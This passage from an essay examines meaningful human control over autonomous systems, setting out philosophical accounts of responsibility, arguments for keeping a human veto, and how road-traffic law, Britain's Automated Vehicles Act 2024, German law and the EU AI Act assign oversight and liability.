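Some philosophers argue that people can control a machine without being able to stop it at the last moment. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed an account of this idea. The term "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. Their account has two conditions:

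- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a veto. Auto-GCAS could meet both even if the pilot were unconscious, because its designers decided in advance when it should act and which harms it should avoid. The Uber car had a human with full authority but did not meet the tracking condition, because its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

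The account explains why a button that nobody has time to press is not control, but it is hard to measure how well a system responds to moral reasons. The tracing condition could also create another moral crumple zone if a company named a junior engineer as the responsible person. To avoid this, the company would have to name someone with the power to delay or change the design.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility to everyone who took part in deciding to delegate a task to the machine. In one of her examples, Jacinta is riding in a self-driving car when a child runs out between parked cars. Patches of sunlight delay detection, and the car asks Jacinta to take over too late for her to do so and hits the child.

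In Porter's account, the harm is attributable both to the person who delegated the driving and to those who designed and approved the car. They are also to blame if they were negligent, if they ignored moral values when they assessed the risk, or if the car's purpose did not justify that risk. This account avoids a responsibility gap, but it may be too strict on someone like Jacinta, who cannot test the sensors and reasonably relies on the regulator's approval. The law can avoid this strictness by making the company answer for the car's driving.

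### The case for keeping a veto

The arithmetic works only if each decision has a right answer, but some decisions are about values. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. They could show that the algorithm was better at predicting who would commit misconduct, but not how many people a court should detain to prevent one offence. People still have to choose the cut-off in the algorithm's ranking of defendants, because that choice depends on how much weight the court gives to liberty and to public safety.

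People can make some value judgements in advance, such as how slowly a car should pass a school, but they cannot foresee every conflict. A driver may have to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through, and someone rushing an injured child to hospital may have good reason to exceed the speed limit. Designers who remove the override have to be confident that such exceptions are rare, or less important than the accidents that drivers cause by overriding wrongly.

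A veto also lets people contest a decision. A defendant can give a judge a reason that the algorithm did not account for, but that reason can change the outcome only if the judge can overrule the algorithm. An appeal afterwards may be enough for a refused loan, which a bank can still grant, but it cannot give back weeks spent in jail. This argument has little force in emergency braking, because neither the driver nor the pedestrian has time to present a reason.

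People also need a way to stop the machine if an attacker takes control of its software or feeds it false data, especially when thousands of vehicles run the same software. The best protection is a physical control inside the vehicle that doesn't depend on that software. A remote override is less secure because an attacker may be able to use it too. A cockpit override is also dangerous when a legitimate user means to crash, as the Germanwings copilot did.

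Finally, it is hard to prove that a machine is better than a person at avoiding rare disasters. Suppose human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. That is more than the 220 million miles Waymo had reported by March 2026, and a major software update could make some of the earlier miles irrelevant. A machine may also be better on average and still fail badly in conditions it has rarely encountered.

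Until the evidence about a machine is strong enough, a human veto can protect against unknown faults. But a veto also causes some accidents, so its defenders cannot assume it is harmless while demanding proof about the machine. A company that keeps a veto for this reason should record how often its supervisors correct the machine's errors and how often they overturn its correct decisions.

These reasons mostly support a veto over decisions that can wait, that depend on values or that apply to a whole fleet. They are much weaker reasons for a veto that a driver has one second to use. Security and unknown faults are also reasons to have a way to shut the machine down.

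### How the law assigns responsibility

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic reflected the human-centred view. Article 13 requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances and to be "at all times in a position to perform all manoeuvres required". Inagaki considered warnings fully compatible with this rule, but not automatic actions that the car initiates. Inagaki and Sheridan went further, concluding that if the human must always be in control, a car could not act for its driver at all.

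The convention's members have since relaxed this rule twice. Under an amendment that took effect in March 2016, a system that influences the driving satisfies Article 13 if it complies with international vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The convention therefore does not require an override for a system that complies with those regulations.

A second amendment, Article 34 bis, took effect in July 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and its laws on operation. This applies only within that country, so a car that may drive itself in one member state is not automatically allowed to do so in another. Japan and the United States are not bound by these amendments because they belong only to an older convention, from 1949.

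The convention allows a machine to drive but lets each country decide who answers for the outcome. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 transfers much of this responsibility from the person in the car to a company. Before a car may drive itself, the government must authorise it, and an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. Regulators can fine this company or suspend the authorisation. Concealing safety information from them is a crime, and senior managers can also be liable for it.

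Under the Act, a person aboard who may have to take over is called the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but still has duties such as insuring it. A takeover request begins a transition period, and the immunity ends when that period ends, even if the user-in-charge has not responded. The car must therefore give the user-in-charge enough time to prepare and take control, and must be able to deal safely with a failure to respond. Cars that need no user-in-charge must have a licensed operator.

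This addresses the double bind better than Article 13 did, because the person aboard is not criminally responsible for driving that only the machine controls. It does not remove the problem completely, because someone who has been reading for an hour may take over within the period and still not understand the traffic. The length of that period will therefore matter a great deal.

An injured pedestrian can claim compensation without first working out who held which of these duties. Under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims can be compensated even when nobody has committed a crime, which weakens the argument that a human must keep control so that someone will pay.

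The 2024 Act also requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. But the authorisation system is not yet fully in operation. In June 2025 the government planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. People who use today's driver-assistance systems in Britain are still the drivers.

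Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires driverless cars to have a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch every car continuously, but has authority over decisions that can wait, while the car handles emergencies.

The European Union's AI Act has a more general rule on human oversight, but the rule affects vehicles less than its wording might suggest. Article 14 requires designers to make sure that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The requirement on over-reliance reflects the risk that a person with a veto may fail to use it well.

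Article 14 covers high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and the courts, but it does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own European safety laws. The European Commission must take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under European laws where Article 14 applies directly.
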